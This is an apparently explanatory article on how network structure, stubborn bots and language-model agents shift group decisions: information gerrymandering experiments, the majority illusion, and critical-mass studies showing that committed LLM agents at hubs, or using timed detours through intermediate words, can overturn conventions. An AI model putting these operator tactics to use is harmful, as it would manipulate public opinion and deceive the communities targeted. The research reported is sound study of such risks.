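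This arrangement would give yellow no advantage if people simply averaged what they saw. Everyone has five listeners and five sources, so with attention split equally, each person's influence weight would be one twelfth and the group would settle midway between the parties. If people copied a random source, unanimity for yellow and for purple would be equally likely. Members of both parties see their own side 60% of the time on average; for purples, this is (4 × 40% + 2 × 100%)/6. The two averages always match when the parties are the same size and everyone has the same number of sources and listeners, because there must then be as many links from yellows to purples as from purples to yellows. Yellow has an advantage only because people react to which side is ahead and hardly at all to how far ahead it is.

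The averages from the behaviour model allow a rough estimate of how much yellow gains. If a poll of three yellows out of five counts as projecting a yellow win, then late in the game the six yellows supply 5.9 yellow votes on average and the four exposed purples another 1.7, for a total of 7.6 out of 12, or just over 63%. But three out of five is exactly 60%, so if a win takes more than 60%, those polls project only deadlock, and the same calculation gives yellow 5.9 votes, or 49%. The influence gap is 0.67 in both cases because it depends on which side is ahead in each poll, whereas players responded to whether either side was about to win. In the real experiment, a side that was ahead in a poll was also projected to win, because the smallest possible lead in a poll of six is four to two, or 67%.

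### What happened in the five conditions

Stewart and colleagues ran the game on five kinds of network. In the table, vote share is the favoured party's share, or yellow's if no party was favoured. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Influence gap | Vote share, model | Vote share, experiment | Games with a winner, model | Games with a winner, experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
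| No assortment | 0 | 50% | 48% (42–54) | 63% | 55% |
| Asymmetric assortment | 0.50 | 60% | 57% (53–60) | 47% | 45% |
| Asymmetric bots | 0.52 | 56% | 53% (51–55) | 19% | 18% |
| Symmetric assortment | 0 | 50% | 51% (47–55) | 18% | 15% |
| Symmetric bots | 0 | 50% | 50% (49–51) | 1% | 0% |

Rearranging the links gave the favoured party an average of 57% of the vote, and as much as 67% in one game. MIT News' *How “information gerrymandering” influences voters* reported this as one party winning up to 60% of the time, which can't be right because more than half of those games ended in deadlock. The 60% is the vote share the model predicted.

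In the third condition, Stewart and colleagues placed six stubborn bots to raise one party's assortment and lower the other's. The bots created about the same influence gap as rearranging the links, but the favoured party averaged only 53% of the vote. So even within one experiment, the size of the influence gap doesn't determine the size of the vote skew. The bots made up a quarter of the group, so a gain of three percentage points is modest for an operator hoping to win votes.

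The bots were far more effective at preventing a decision. Only 18% of games with asymmetric bots produced a winner, compared with 55% in the baseline. A bot never compromises, so each one replaces a player who might have helped the other side win.

The skew in vote share was significant with rearranged links (P = 0.003) and with bots (P = 0.002). The effect on wins was significant with rearranged links (P = 0.02) but not with bots (P = 0.2). All the tests were one-sided, testing for an effect only in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, and doubling the P values to allow for both directions wouldn't change which results are significant.

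That last result is weak evidence in either direction. The study had 2,520 participants, but the relevant sample size is the number of games, which was 120. The published totals are consistent with 40 games for asymmetric bots and 20 for each other condition. If so, only seven games with asymmetric bots had a winner, and a 5–2 split between the parties would give the reported P value. One party would have had to win all seven for the result to be significant. The result for rearranged links may also rest on few games, since it matches what eight wins in nine decided games would give.

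How far the findings apply outside the laboratory depends mainly on voters' incentives. The players had belonged to their party for a few minutes and knew it only as a colour. Committed partisans may prefer deadlock to defeat, and Stewart and colleagues point out that such people act like stubborn agents whatever polls they see. The game also pays players to join the side that is about to win, which makes sense for a board or legislature that needs broad agreement to get anything done. In an ordinary majority vote, one side wins anyway, so a voter who expects to lose has less reason to switch. The bots also ran a one-line script and couldn't argue, adapt or explain themselves, so the experiment doesn't test how much influence a language model might add by persuasion.

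### The deadlock dilemma

A party disadvantaged by an influence gap can close it by raising its own assortment, which means having its members see more of one another. In the fourth condition, both parties had done this. Neither had an advantage, and only 15% of games produced a winner (P = 0.006 for the drop from the baseline). When both parties had bots, every game ended in deadlock.

Stewart and colleagues compare this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The payments suggest a somewhat different game, because retaliating evened up the votes but reduced the retaliators' earnings. In the baseline, a player earned about 69 cents per game on average, because 55% of games had a winner and those games paid an average of $1.25 per player. When both parties gerrymandered,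 the average fell to 19 cents. When only one party gerrymandered, 45% of games had a winner, and members of the other party earned at least 50 cents in each of those games. They therefore averaged at least 22 cents per game, and probably nearer 30.

That is closer to the game of chicken, where both sides do worst if neither gives way. The difference is based on a handful of decided games, so it could easily be chance. If it is real, though, a party that cares about getting something done would have a reason to tolerate some skew, which it wouldn't have in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A party that cares only about beating the other side would retaliate regardless, and would lose nothing it valued in a deadlock.

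### Larger networks, legislatures and online debate

To study larger and less regular groups, Stewart and colleagues ran their behaviour model on 100,000 simulated networks in which a few members had many links and most had few. With equal parties, information gerrymandering skewed the vote by up to 40%, which means one party won about nine votes in ten (a 50% skew would mean it won every vote). When one party was twice as large as the other, a favourable network could still give the smaller one a majority. In further simulations, they made a fifth of players refuse to compromise and varied the parties' sizes from 50:50 to 80:20. The influence gap accounted for at least 40% of the variation in vote share, a strong relationship that still left up to 60% unexplained.

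The main criticism is that people tend to form clusters in which most members know one another, and neither the experiments nor these simulations had clusters built in. Bara and colleagues put the same simulated voters into groups of 20 divided into communities, and varied how much links crossed between communities. With parties of equal size, the correlation between influence gap and result fell below 0.3. When party sizes varied, the gap explained 84% of the variation in results across more than 33,000 simulated elections. Each party's starting size alone explained 88%, and the two measures together explained 90%.

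The comparison slightly understates the usefulness of the influence gap. A head count is bound to predict well when party sizes vary and most people stay loyal, but it predicts nothing when the parties are equal, which is the case that makes gerrymandering interesting. The weak correlation when the parties are equal is a more serious problem, because someone who measured a large gap in a clustered network could not say with much confidence who would win.

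Bara and colleagues also calculated the gap for completely separate communities and equal parties. If no community is evenly split, a party's gap is the share of communities where it has the majority minus the share where it is outnumbered. A party that leads in one community out of three has a gap of −1/3. The measure then reduces to counting districts won, as in electoral gerrymandering.

Stewart and colleagues then looked for influence gaps in real politics. For legislatures, they treated lawmakers as linked if they had co-sponsored bills. They found significant gaps between governing and non-governing parties in both chambers of the Italian and Romanian parliaments, but only in the lower chambers of the Czech and French parliaments. They also found gaps in three datasets on online politics in the United States. Links among political blogs in 2004 and mentions on Twitter in 2010 favoured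 Republicans, while news consumption in 2016 favoured Democrats. The gaps were about as large as those that shifted the vote by more than ten percentage points in the model and experiments.

In the US Congress, co-sponsorship records from 1973 to 2007 show that Democrats consistently saw mostly their own side. Republicans did so to a lesser degree until 1994, when their exposure to their own side rose sharply. It stayed nearly as high as the Democrats' from then on. In the game, deadlock resulted when both parties saw mostly their own side.

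The legislative gaps suggest that lopsided networks are common, but they don't show that these networks changed any decisions. Co-sponsoring a bill is a form of agreement, so members of a cohesive party will appear linked mostly to each other even if they know what the other side intends. Lawmakers can also learn from party whips, newspapers and public votes, so they have much more information than a poll of six people would give them.

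Information gerrymanders can also arise without anyone planning them. The Fulcrum's *Here's what happens when political bubbles collide*, an article by members of the research team, notes that real networks grow out of what individuals do and how platforms influence them. A platform could also tilt a network without adding or removing a link. In *Adversarial attacks on voter model dynamics in complex networks*, Chiyomaru and Takemoto (2022) simulated members who copy their contacts' opinions, starting with 80% on one side. At every step, an attacker slightly strengthened the links from contacts who held the minority opinion and slightly weakened all the others. Changes of 1% or less were enough to reverse the majority, while random changes of the same size did nothing. Larger networks were easier to sway because the small changes add up across members.

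Such an attacker would have to know everyone's current opinion and control how strongly each contact influences them. Few people can do both, but a system that ranks posts comes close, since showing a friend's posts slightly more often is much like strengthening a link. The simulated members also had no preferences of their own, unlike the players in the voter game. A push of 1% would have made little difference to most of those players.

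### The majority illusion

Everyone in the main experiments had the same number of links. Members can get a false picture of the group even more easily when the network has hubs, because so many people see each hub's preference. In a group of 100, for example, four members might be hubs, with each of the other 96 linked to two hubs and one ordinary member. If the four hubs want a lift and everyone else wants a roof, all 96 see two of their three contacts favouring the lift, although only 4% of the group wants it. If four ordinary members want the lift instead, nobody sees a majority for it.

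Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015) named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* and measured how large it can get. They trace it to the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. A person with fifty links is fifty times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as a person with one. An opinion common among well-connected people is therefore over-represented in what everybody else sees.

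In simulated networks of 10,000 members, Lerman and colleagues gave 5% of the members some trait. In the networks with the most extreme hubs, between 60% and 80% of all members could see the trait in most of their contacts. This illusion that a rare trait is common grew as the researchers moved the trait to better-connected members, and when hubs were linked mainly to people with few other contacts. In a real network of political blogs, giving the trait to 20% of the blogs could make it look like the majority to 60–70% of all the blogs. The researchers assigned the traits themselves, so these figures show how widespread the illusion can be in these networks, not how often people are actually misled.

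False impressions matter more if people act on them. Lerman and colleagues drew a network of 14 members, three of whom had adopted some behaviour, and assumed that the others would follow once half their contacts had. Depending on where the three are in the network, the behaviour can spread to everyone or to nobody else. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives an example from real friendships in a 34-person karate club. If eight particular members hold an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 find that at least half of their friends hold it.

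Most members of a large group seem unlikely to misjudge the majority opinion by accident. Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*, proved that if opinions are scattered at random, the probability of this happening goes to zero as the network grows. If opinions depend on how many links people have, the probability still goes to zero in a network where all links are equally likely, but it can go to one in a network with hubs and some geography. An operator of AI accounts could exploit this, because accounts that share an opinion and collect followers make opinions depend on the number of links.

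The majority illusion doesn't require hubs. Venema-Los and colleagues note that most members of a network can be wrong about the majority even when everyone has the same number of links, which makes the illusion similar to information gerrymandering. The twelve voters above don't quite meet the definition, because they are split six to six and have no majority to misjudge. *What Makes Majority Illusion Easy to Detect?* (2026) gives an example with ten members, six blue and four red, in which every member sees mostly red.

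Anyone who can see a whole network and every member's opinion can easily count who is misled. It is harder to determine whether some assignment of opinions would create a majority illusion in a given network. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* reports that this problem is NP-hard when the illusion has to cover more than half of the members. Checking in advance that a large network is safe from such an illusion may therefore be impractical.

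### Language-model agents in similar games

Language models have played a game with much the same conflict. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) reports experiments in which 36 agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices. Half earned £0.20 for red and £0.15 for blue, the other half earned the reverse, and no agent earned anything unless all 36 agreed. Unanimity is a stricter requirement than 60%, but compromise also costs much less in this game.

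Agents built on six open models agreed in only 7.6% of 2,160 games, whereas people had agreed in between 18% and 95% of similar games, depending on the set-up. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 71% of 180 games, mostly because it gave up its preferred colour more readily when its neighbours disagreed. But the network could still prevent agreement. When agents could not send messages, ChatGPT agreed in 28 of 30 games on a network with hubs and in none of 30 on a network of nine tight groups of four, where each group settled on a colour and had little reason to change it. Symmetric assortment causes the same problem in the voter game, although here nobody had sorted the agents by preference.

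Messages helped ChatGPT escape it in 18 of 30 games. Jones and colleagues found that its agents told recipients about parts of the network they couldn't see, such as a larger blue cluster beyond their neighbours. The players in the voter game had only their polls. A group should be harder to gerrymander if its members honestly tell each other what they see.

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, also found that separating agents by opinion preserves disagreement. Their agents debated in pairs whether a ship with all its parts replaced is still the same ship. Opinions converged more when agents were linked to others who disagreed with them, while distinct camps could survive when agents were linked to others who shared their view. The strength of this effect depended on which of two models they used.

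Being well connected did not help a minority of agents. In one set of games, Jones and colleagues gave the five best-connected agents a preference for red and the other 31 a preference for blue. Open models reached agreement in 26 of 180 such games, always on blue. In earlier experiments with people, however, well-connected minorities often got their colour. The minority agents were free to give in, and ChatGPT did not play this version. Hubs that refuse to give in may do better. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), when a setting called context width was narrow, a group of agents converged on the wrong answer of a confident hub. The group recovered when the setting was wide.

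*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) argues that the network is nearly irrelevant for language models. The study measured how eight small open models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that revised in the same way. The network's connectivity explained essentially none of the variation in final opinions. In smaller groups of twelve real agents, changing the network's shape moved their average confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Each model had its own drift, which outweighed everything else over many exchanges.

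This is a good reason to ask which model the agents run on before asking how they are linked. The study doesn't test information gerrymandering, because the agents had no parties or payoffs and Dhayalkar varied how connected the networks were without arranging who saw which opinions. In the worked example, all twelve voters could keep five links and the influence gap could still be 0.67 or zero, depending on who was linked to whom. Like the scripted bots in the voter game, stubborn agents were better at blocking agreement than at bringing others to their view. Making a tenth of the population stubborn moved the average opinion by at most 0.15, but for one model it cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 91% to 17%.

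How much the arrangement of links matters may depend on the agents' incentives. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model play six games, varying only who could see whose past moves. In games where doing well individually also helped the group, the arrangement of a fixed number of links made almost no difference. In games that gave agents an incentive to free-ride or crowd each other out, the arrangement did matter, and two clusters joined by a narrow bridge were reliably the worst. The voter game falls between these types, since everybody wants a decision but the parties want different ones.

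Applying the influence gap to language models would also require knowing what they respond to. The formula uses the proportion of a member's sources on each side, but *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may respond instead to the number of its contacts who have adopted something. An agent with ten yellow sources out of fifty would then be drawn more strongly to yellow than an agent with three out of five, although only the second agent sees a yellow majority.

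## How few committed agents can overturn a convention

The players in the voter game wanted different outcomes, but many conventions involve no such conflict. The residents may not care whether they call their meeting room the lounge or the common room, as long as everyone turns up in the same place. Once they settle on a name, each has a reason to keep using it because the others do. A few stubborn agents that insist on the other name may have almost no effect, or they may convert the whole group. The smallest share of stubborn agents that overturns an established convention is its critical mass. Researchers usually define it as the smallest share that succeeds in at least half of their test runs.

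### The naming game

Most estimates of critical mass come from the naming game, in which members meet in pairs and try to agree on a word. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) gives the standard rules. Every member keeps a list of the names it knows, and each step goes as follows:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
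3. If the listener already knows that name, both of them delete all their other names.
4. If the listener doesn't know it, the listener adds it to their list.

Suppose everyone says "lounge" until some stubborn agents arrive that only ever say "common room". A resident who hears the new name then knows both names and uses each half the time, until a successful match makes them drop one. These undecided residents make tipping possible because they pass on the new name without being stubborn.

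The rules lead to a pair of equations for a very large group in which anyone can meet anyone. Let p be the share of stubborn agents. Among the other members, let a be the share who know only the new name, b the share who know only the old one and c the share who know both. Then

rate of change of a = c² + ac − ab + 1.5pc

rate of change of b = c² + bc − ab − pb

The last term in each line is the direct effect of the stubborn agents, and the other terms describe ordinary members meeting each other. The group comes to rest when both rates are zero. With 5% stubborn agents, 89% of the group still know only the old name at that point, and 6% know both. With 9%, the figures are 74% and 12%. When the share of stubborn agents reaches just under 10%, this resting point disappears and the new name takes over completely.

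Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, found this threshold of about 10%. Below it, the time a takeover needs grows exponentially with the size of the group, so doubling a large group roughly squares the wait. Above it, doubling the group adds only a constant amount to the wait. A minority below the threshold would still win eventually, as a lone stubborn agent does in the averaging model, but in a large group this would take too long to happen in practice. Xie and colleagues placed the stubborn agents at random and saw similar behaviour in simulated networks with and without hubs.

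The 10% figure depends on the assumptions. *Analytic Treatment of Tipping Points for Social Consensus in Large Random Networks* (2013) found that the tipping point shifts when members have few links. According to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), thresholds range from 10% to 40% when some committed members are more committed than others.

### People need a larger push

Centola and colleagues tested the idea on people in 2018. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), 194 participants in ten online groups played a repeated game until each group agreed on a name for a pictured face. The researchers then added bots that kept proposing a different name, varying the share of bots from 15% to 35% across the groups. The threshold for overturning the agreed name was about 25%.

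Overturning a convention among people may take a larger committed minority than the model predicts, because people remember more than their last successful match. The 25% figure is also imprecise, since it comes from ten groups of about twenty people, where one extra bot changes the share by several percentage points. Observations outside the laboratory vary far more. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites estimates from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

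### Language models make some conventions much weaker than others

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the naming game with language models. In their version, two agents choose a name at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last few interactions but no mention that it belongs to a group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a shared name, usually within 15 rounds, with about one turn per agent in each round.

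To measure critical mass, the share of agents needed to overturn a convention, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added committed agents that always chose another. The result depended on the model and on which letter the group started with. One committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough with Llama 3 70B, while Llama 2 needed 16 out of 24 (67%). With Llama 3.1, groups that started with the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

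A letter can be the weaker convention even if individual agents show no clear preference against it at first. Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M almost evenly on its first turn. But an agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up as agents keep meeting, so testing a single agent at the start would not reveal which convention its group will favour.

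These percentages are not directly comparable with the 10% from theory. For every model except Llama 3 70B, the convention had to flip within 30 rounds, which makes a minority look weaker than it would without a deadline. Chance also has more effect in a group of 24 than in the infinite group that the equations assume.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) removed most of the second problem by calculating thresholds for groups so large that size no longer matters. They tested every pair among eight words for emotions, using four open models. With a DeepSeek model, committed agents making up 3% of the group could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Other switches were impossible however many committed agents took part.

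An operator facing a strong convention could try a detour, moving the group first to a third word and then to the target. Flint and colleagues found that this sometimes worked when a direct push could not, but fewer than one in ten detours through a single word reduced the total number of agents needed. Making a third word available without anyone promoting it lowered the threshold more often than the detour did.

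Switching targets at the right time could also reduce the number of committed agents needed. In one simulated group of Qwen agents, 14% succeeded by briefly promoting an intermediate word before changing to their real target, whereas promoting the target from the start would have taken 17%. Switching too early left the old word in place, and switching too late left the group stuck on the intermediate one. Such opportunities existed in fewer than one in five transitions. An operator would need to know the model and the available words very well to use them, although someone who could run a copy of the group in advance might learn enough to do so.

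### What happens when the stubborn agents are hubs

In all these experiments with language models, any agent could meet any other, so no position was better than the rest. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured critical mass on networks and compared stubborn agents at hubs with stubborn agents elsewhere.

Passaro and colleagues used policies extracted from four models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4), because querying a language model for every move of 10,000 agents would cost too much. A policy is a table that gives the model's probability of choosing each of two words after every possible history. An agent that remembers up to five interactions, each with four possible combinations of words, can have 1,365 histories. A simulated agent looks up its history in the table and draws a word with the listed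 probability. The eleven word pairs, such as she/he and young/old, came from a benchmark for stereotypes.

The tipping tests used 10,000 agents. On the most uneven network, members had 4 to 100 links, with an average of 8.6. On a nearly even one, most had four or five. Each ordinary agent started with a full memory of agreement on one word, while the stubborn agents always chose the other. Passaro and colleagues ran each set-up 200 times and searched for the smallest share of stubborn agents that flipped the group in at least half of the runs. The table pools all four models, all eleven pairs and both directions of change. Its last column gives the estimated share of all turns that the stubborn agents take when their number equals the median, based on how many links each member has.

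| Network | Position of stubborn agents | Median critical mass | Mean critical mass | Share of all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most uneven | Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% | 16% |
| Most uneven | Random | 16.0% | 21.1% | 16% |
| Most uneven | Fewest links | 34.9% | 36.6% | 17% |
| Nearly even | Hubs | 6.4% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Random | 12.8% | 19.0% | 13% |
| Nearly even | Fewest links | 15.4% | 21.3% | 13% |

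On the uneven network, an operator needs about 260 agents to overturn a convention if they are placed at the hubs, 1,600 if they are placed at random and 3,490 if they are placed in the positions with the fewest links. This order held for every model, word pair and direction, apart from ties.

### Why hubs need fewer agents

The last column suggests that, at the median, the group tips once stubborn agents account for about a sixth of what its members hear, whether that takes hundreds of agents or thousands. In this version of the game, the agents at both ends of a randomly chosen link take a turn, so an agent with ten times as many links takes ten times as many turns. The best-connected 2.5% of agents on the uneven network have 55 links on average, more than six times the overall average. They therefore take about 16% of all turns, the same share as a random 16% of agents would take.

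In the averaging model with two-way links and equally divided attention, these shares would also equal the agents' combined influence weights. Degree is therefore a better guide to tipping than the number of agents. However, the match is calculated from medians, and individual word pairs can differ from it.

The advantage of occupying hubs also depends on hubs interacting more often than other members. If every member started the same number of conversations with randomly chosen contacts, a typical hub on this network would take part in about 3.7 times as many interactions as the average member, instead of 6.3 times. Occupying hubs should still help, but by less. Neither rule describes a real account with a large audience, which may post no more often than anyone else yet reach all its followers with each post.

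Passaro and colleagues tested the role of exposure more directly in groups that had no stubborn agents and were still forming a convention. Members with few links typically needed about one and a half times as many rounds as hubs to reach a given rate of successful matches. To find out whether hubs gained from having the same neighbours throughout, the researchers reshuffled all the links before every interaction while keeping each agent's number of links the same. The hubs' lead was almost unchanged by the time 80% of interactions had succeeded, so their greater number of interactions was enough to explain it.

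Fixed neighbours did matter earlier. At a success rate of 60%, reshuffling delayed members with few links by 15% and hubs by only 4%, because a member with four regular partners can quickly agree with them on something. These local agreements hinder wider ones. Reshuffled networks reached consensus 14% faster at the median, and the slowest cases sped up most. Passaro and colleagues did not repeat the tipping tests on reshuffled networks, so this experiment supports, but does not settle, the explanation for hubs' lower thresholds.

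### When the convention matters more than the position

Some conventions are so weak that the position of committed agents hardly matters. Even with no committed agents, a consensus among Llama agents on "her" rather than "his" collapsed on most of the networks, and a consensus on "short" rather than "tall" collapsed on all of them. In six of Llama's nine other pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn a consensus on the weaker word. The tests were too coarse to compare positions reliably at such low numbers.

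Other conventions are almost impossible to overturn. With QwQ, stubborn agents had to make up 97.7% of the group to change the convention for the pair young/old in one direction, even when they filled the hubs first, but less than 0.1% to change it in the other. Choosing better positions can't make up for a difference that large, so an operator would gain more from learning which word a model favours than from finding the network's hubs. Cases like these raise the mean critical mass at hubs to more than three times the median.

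When Passaro and colleagues placed stubborn agents at random, most models were easier to tip on sparse networks than in a fully mixed group, but Llama again showed the reverse. For Phi-4's weaker words, the median critical mass fell from 26% in the mixed group to 10% on a network where each agent had four links. For Llama's stronger words, the critical mass rose from 24% in the mixed group to 31% on the sparse network. Across models and directions, the expected order of networks held in five out of eight cases. Safety tests on mixed groups can therefore make a group look either more or less robust than it will be once its agents have fixed contacts.

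The network occasionally determined which convention agents adopted. GPT-4o agents in large mixed groups always settled on "she" over "he", but in groups of 10,000 where each agent had four links, 95% of runs settled on "he". Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in mixed groups of a thousand or more, but always did on the two most even networks. Reshuffling the links removed that agreement, so it depended on agents having regular partners.

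An agent's position involves more than its number of links. In a smaller experiment, *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) held that number constant by putting 16 Gemini agents on eight networks in which every agent had exactly three links. Agents with high betweenness, which connected different parts of a network, matched their partners less often than other agents did. They heard different letters from each side. The experiment had no stubborn agents, so it doesn't show whether one in such a position could win over both sides or would only keep them apart.

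Longer memory also made clustered networks settle faster and more open ones settle more slowly. Clustered networks took 926 rounds (each a single meeting of two agents) when agents remembered two interactions, but about 190 when they remembered ten. More open networks took 419 rounds with a memory of two and 615 with a memory of ten. When a network settled quickly, different clusters had often settled on different letters. Passaro and colleagues fixed memory at five interactions, so their thresholds may change for agents that remember more.

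### Why another study found that the network hardly matters

Passaro and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Dhayalkar, who found that a network's connectivity had almost no effect on where a group's opinion ended up. That finding rests on 73,080 measured exchanges (some of them controls without a peer's message), from which Dhayalkar calculated how much weight an agent gave to its peer's stated confidence:

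weight = (new confidence − old confidence) / (peer's confidence − old confidence)

If an agent at 50% hears a peer say 80% and moves to 65%, the weight is 0.5, as in ordinary averaging. If it moves to 44%, the weight is −0.2, because it has moved away from its peer. Depending on the model, between 5% and 24% of exchanges with a clear disagreement had negative weights. DeGroot's averaging model cannot reproduce negative weights, because its agents never move away from an opinion they hear.

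The averaging model also fails to account for drift. When two agents exchange opinions and weight each other equally, averaging leaves their mean unchanged, but language models often shifted it. The smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, raised a pair's average confidence by about 0.23 on true claims and 0.25 on false ones, so it was agreeing with whatever it read. Llama 3.1 8B raised the average on true claims and lowered it on false ones. Even a small drift adds up over repeated exchanges. A group that starts at 30% confidence and gains two percentage points per round reaches 90% after thirty rounds. Groups built on four of the eight models ended up believing false claims.

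This explains why connectivity had so little effect. Connectivity measures how fast a network would even out disagreements if its members averaged their views. If every agent drifts in the same direction, the speed of mixing makes little difference. Changing the wording of the messages had a much larger effect, shifting the final mean by an average of 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model.

Dhayalkar's stubborn agents, at most a tenth of the group, prevented agreement but did not bring the group to their view. This result may partly reflect how Dhayalkar measured agreement. The stubborn agents stayed at 95% confidence, and a group counted as agreeing if the standard deviation of its opinions was below 0.12. If that calculation includes the stubborn agents, they could have prevented agreement simply by continuing to disagree. For example, if they make up 10% of a group and the other 90% all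 hold exactly 20% confidence, the standard deviation is 0.225 and the group fails the test.

| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the same word as a partner | State confidence in a claim |
| Models | Four, with up to 70 billion parameters or more | Eight, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| What varied | Type of network, position and share of stubborn agents | Connectivity, density, starting opinions, wording and share of stubborn agents |
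| Outcome | Whether the group adopts the stubborn agents' word | Average confidence and whether the group agrees |
| People taking part | None | None |

The two sets of results are compatible. Dhayalkar did not compare stubborn agents at hubs with stubborn agents elsewhere, the comparison in which Passaro and colleagues found their largest effect. Their results also suggest that a tenth of the group, if scattered at random, would usually fail to overturn a convention, because the median threshold on their most uneven network was 16%.

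The tasks also give agents different reasons to change their answers. In the naming game, neither "lounge" nor "common room" is more correct, so an agent has only its partners' choices and its own leanings to go on. A model asked whether goldfish have a three-second memory already has some basis for an answer. Hubs should therefore matter most when a group needs to coordinate and has little other basis for choosing. Putting Dhayalkar's stubborn agents at the hubs would test this well and require little change to the simulation.

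### Behaviour that needs several contacts

In a complex contagion, people adopt something only after several of their contacts have. Someone might try a new messaging app when two friends use it but not when one does. Suppose people stand in a ring, each linked to the two nearest people on either side, and each adopts once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours adopt, the next person along is linked to both and follows, and so on around the ring. If the same number of links are scattered at random across a large group, two adopters rarely share a contact, so the behaviour usually stops with them.

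For the same reason, if people switch only after two of their contacts have, a single stubborn hub converts nobody, however many links it has, but two hubs with the same audience can convert all of it. In the marketing models of Kempe and colleagues, a second hub with the same audience could be almost worthless, but here the pair is effective because their audiences overlap. An operator with several accounts would then do better to connect them to the same people than to spread them out.

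*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that minor changes to the threshold model reverse the advantage that tight clusters have on the ring, so that random, far-reaching links speed up the spread again. Whether an operator should concentrate or scatter accounts therefore depends on how strictly people follow their thresholds, which is hard to observe from outside.

AI agents may have lower thresholds than people. Feng, Hitz and colleagues compared the two in *npj Complexity* (6 November 2026). According to Век's *Как ИИ-агенты могут влиять на распространение идей в социальных сетях* (2026), a Russian news report, the study used answers from 277 people about energy policies and 284 people about switching to a messaging app. The questions varied how many others supported a policy or already used the app. Five language models that answered similar questions generally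 needed fewer examples of other people's choices before following them.

Feng and colleagues then simulated how a behaviour would spread through 18 real friendship networks of American teenagers, replacing some of the people with AI agents. Even a fairly small share of agents increased the number of members who eventually adopted the behaviour. The finding that models yield more readily than people comes from comparing their answers, but the effect on adoption was only simulated. The study did not test whether bots change people's minds in a real community.

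Models can follow a majority even when they gain nothing by it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study by De Marzo and colleagues in which each agent saw everyone's choice between two meaningless options and then chose again. The agents had no memory and received no reward for matching, yet most models leaned toward the more popular option. The largest group that could reach consensus ranged from about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B to at least 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

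Stubborn agents influence a group by defending a position of their own, while agents of this kind do so by adopting other people's positions early. Each one gives a hesitant person another contact who has adopted, which may be the one that person was waiting for. If many members of a network use such agents, an operator could need fewer stubborn accounts to start a cascade, because other people's assistants would help spread it. The same readiness to follow could also help a correction spread, provided that enough members adopt it first.

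## Where bots sit on social platforms and how they gain reach

Researchers placed the stubborn agents at hubs in the simulations and gave the scripted bots their audience in the voter game. On a social platform, a bot has to attract an audience of people who are free to ignore it. People who see its posts may keep their opinions, and those who change their minds may still vote as before or not vote at all. Platform data mostly cover who saw a post, and only roughly, because they record who reposted or mentioned whom, not who read what.

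Most of the evidence comes from Twitter (now X) between 2015 and 2018, before language models could run accounts. The bots of that period mainly retweeted, passing other accounts' posts on to their own followers.

### Loud accounts at the edge of the network

The evidence that bots matter comes largely from the 2016 American presidential campaign. In *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) collected nearly 14 million tweets that linked to articles from 120 websites known for false or misleading news. They scored accounts with Botometer, a classifier that uses an account's behaviour to estimate how automated it is. In a random sample of 915 accounts that had shared such articles, it labelled 6% (about 55) as bots. These accounts posted 31% of the tweets, about seven times as many per account as the rest.

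Bots were especially common among accounts that shared an article in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter. Shao and colleagues suggest that this early sharing exposes more people to the article and helps it go viral. But they examined timing only for the 1,000 most viral stories, so we can't tell from their study whether articles with early bots spread more widely than articles without them.

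Accounts with the highest bot scores also tended to mention users with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets linking to the same false claim about illegal votes. But the hubs of the retweet network, the accounts retweeted most, were unlikely to be bots. When the researchers removed accounts from the network one at a time, removing these hubs reduced circulation most. Removing the accounts most likely to be bots was the second-best way to reduce the number of different articles in circulation.

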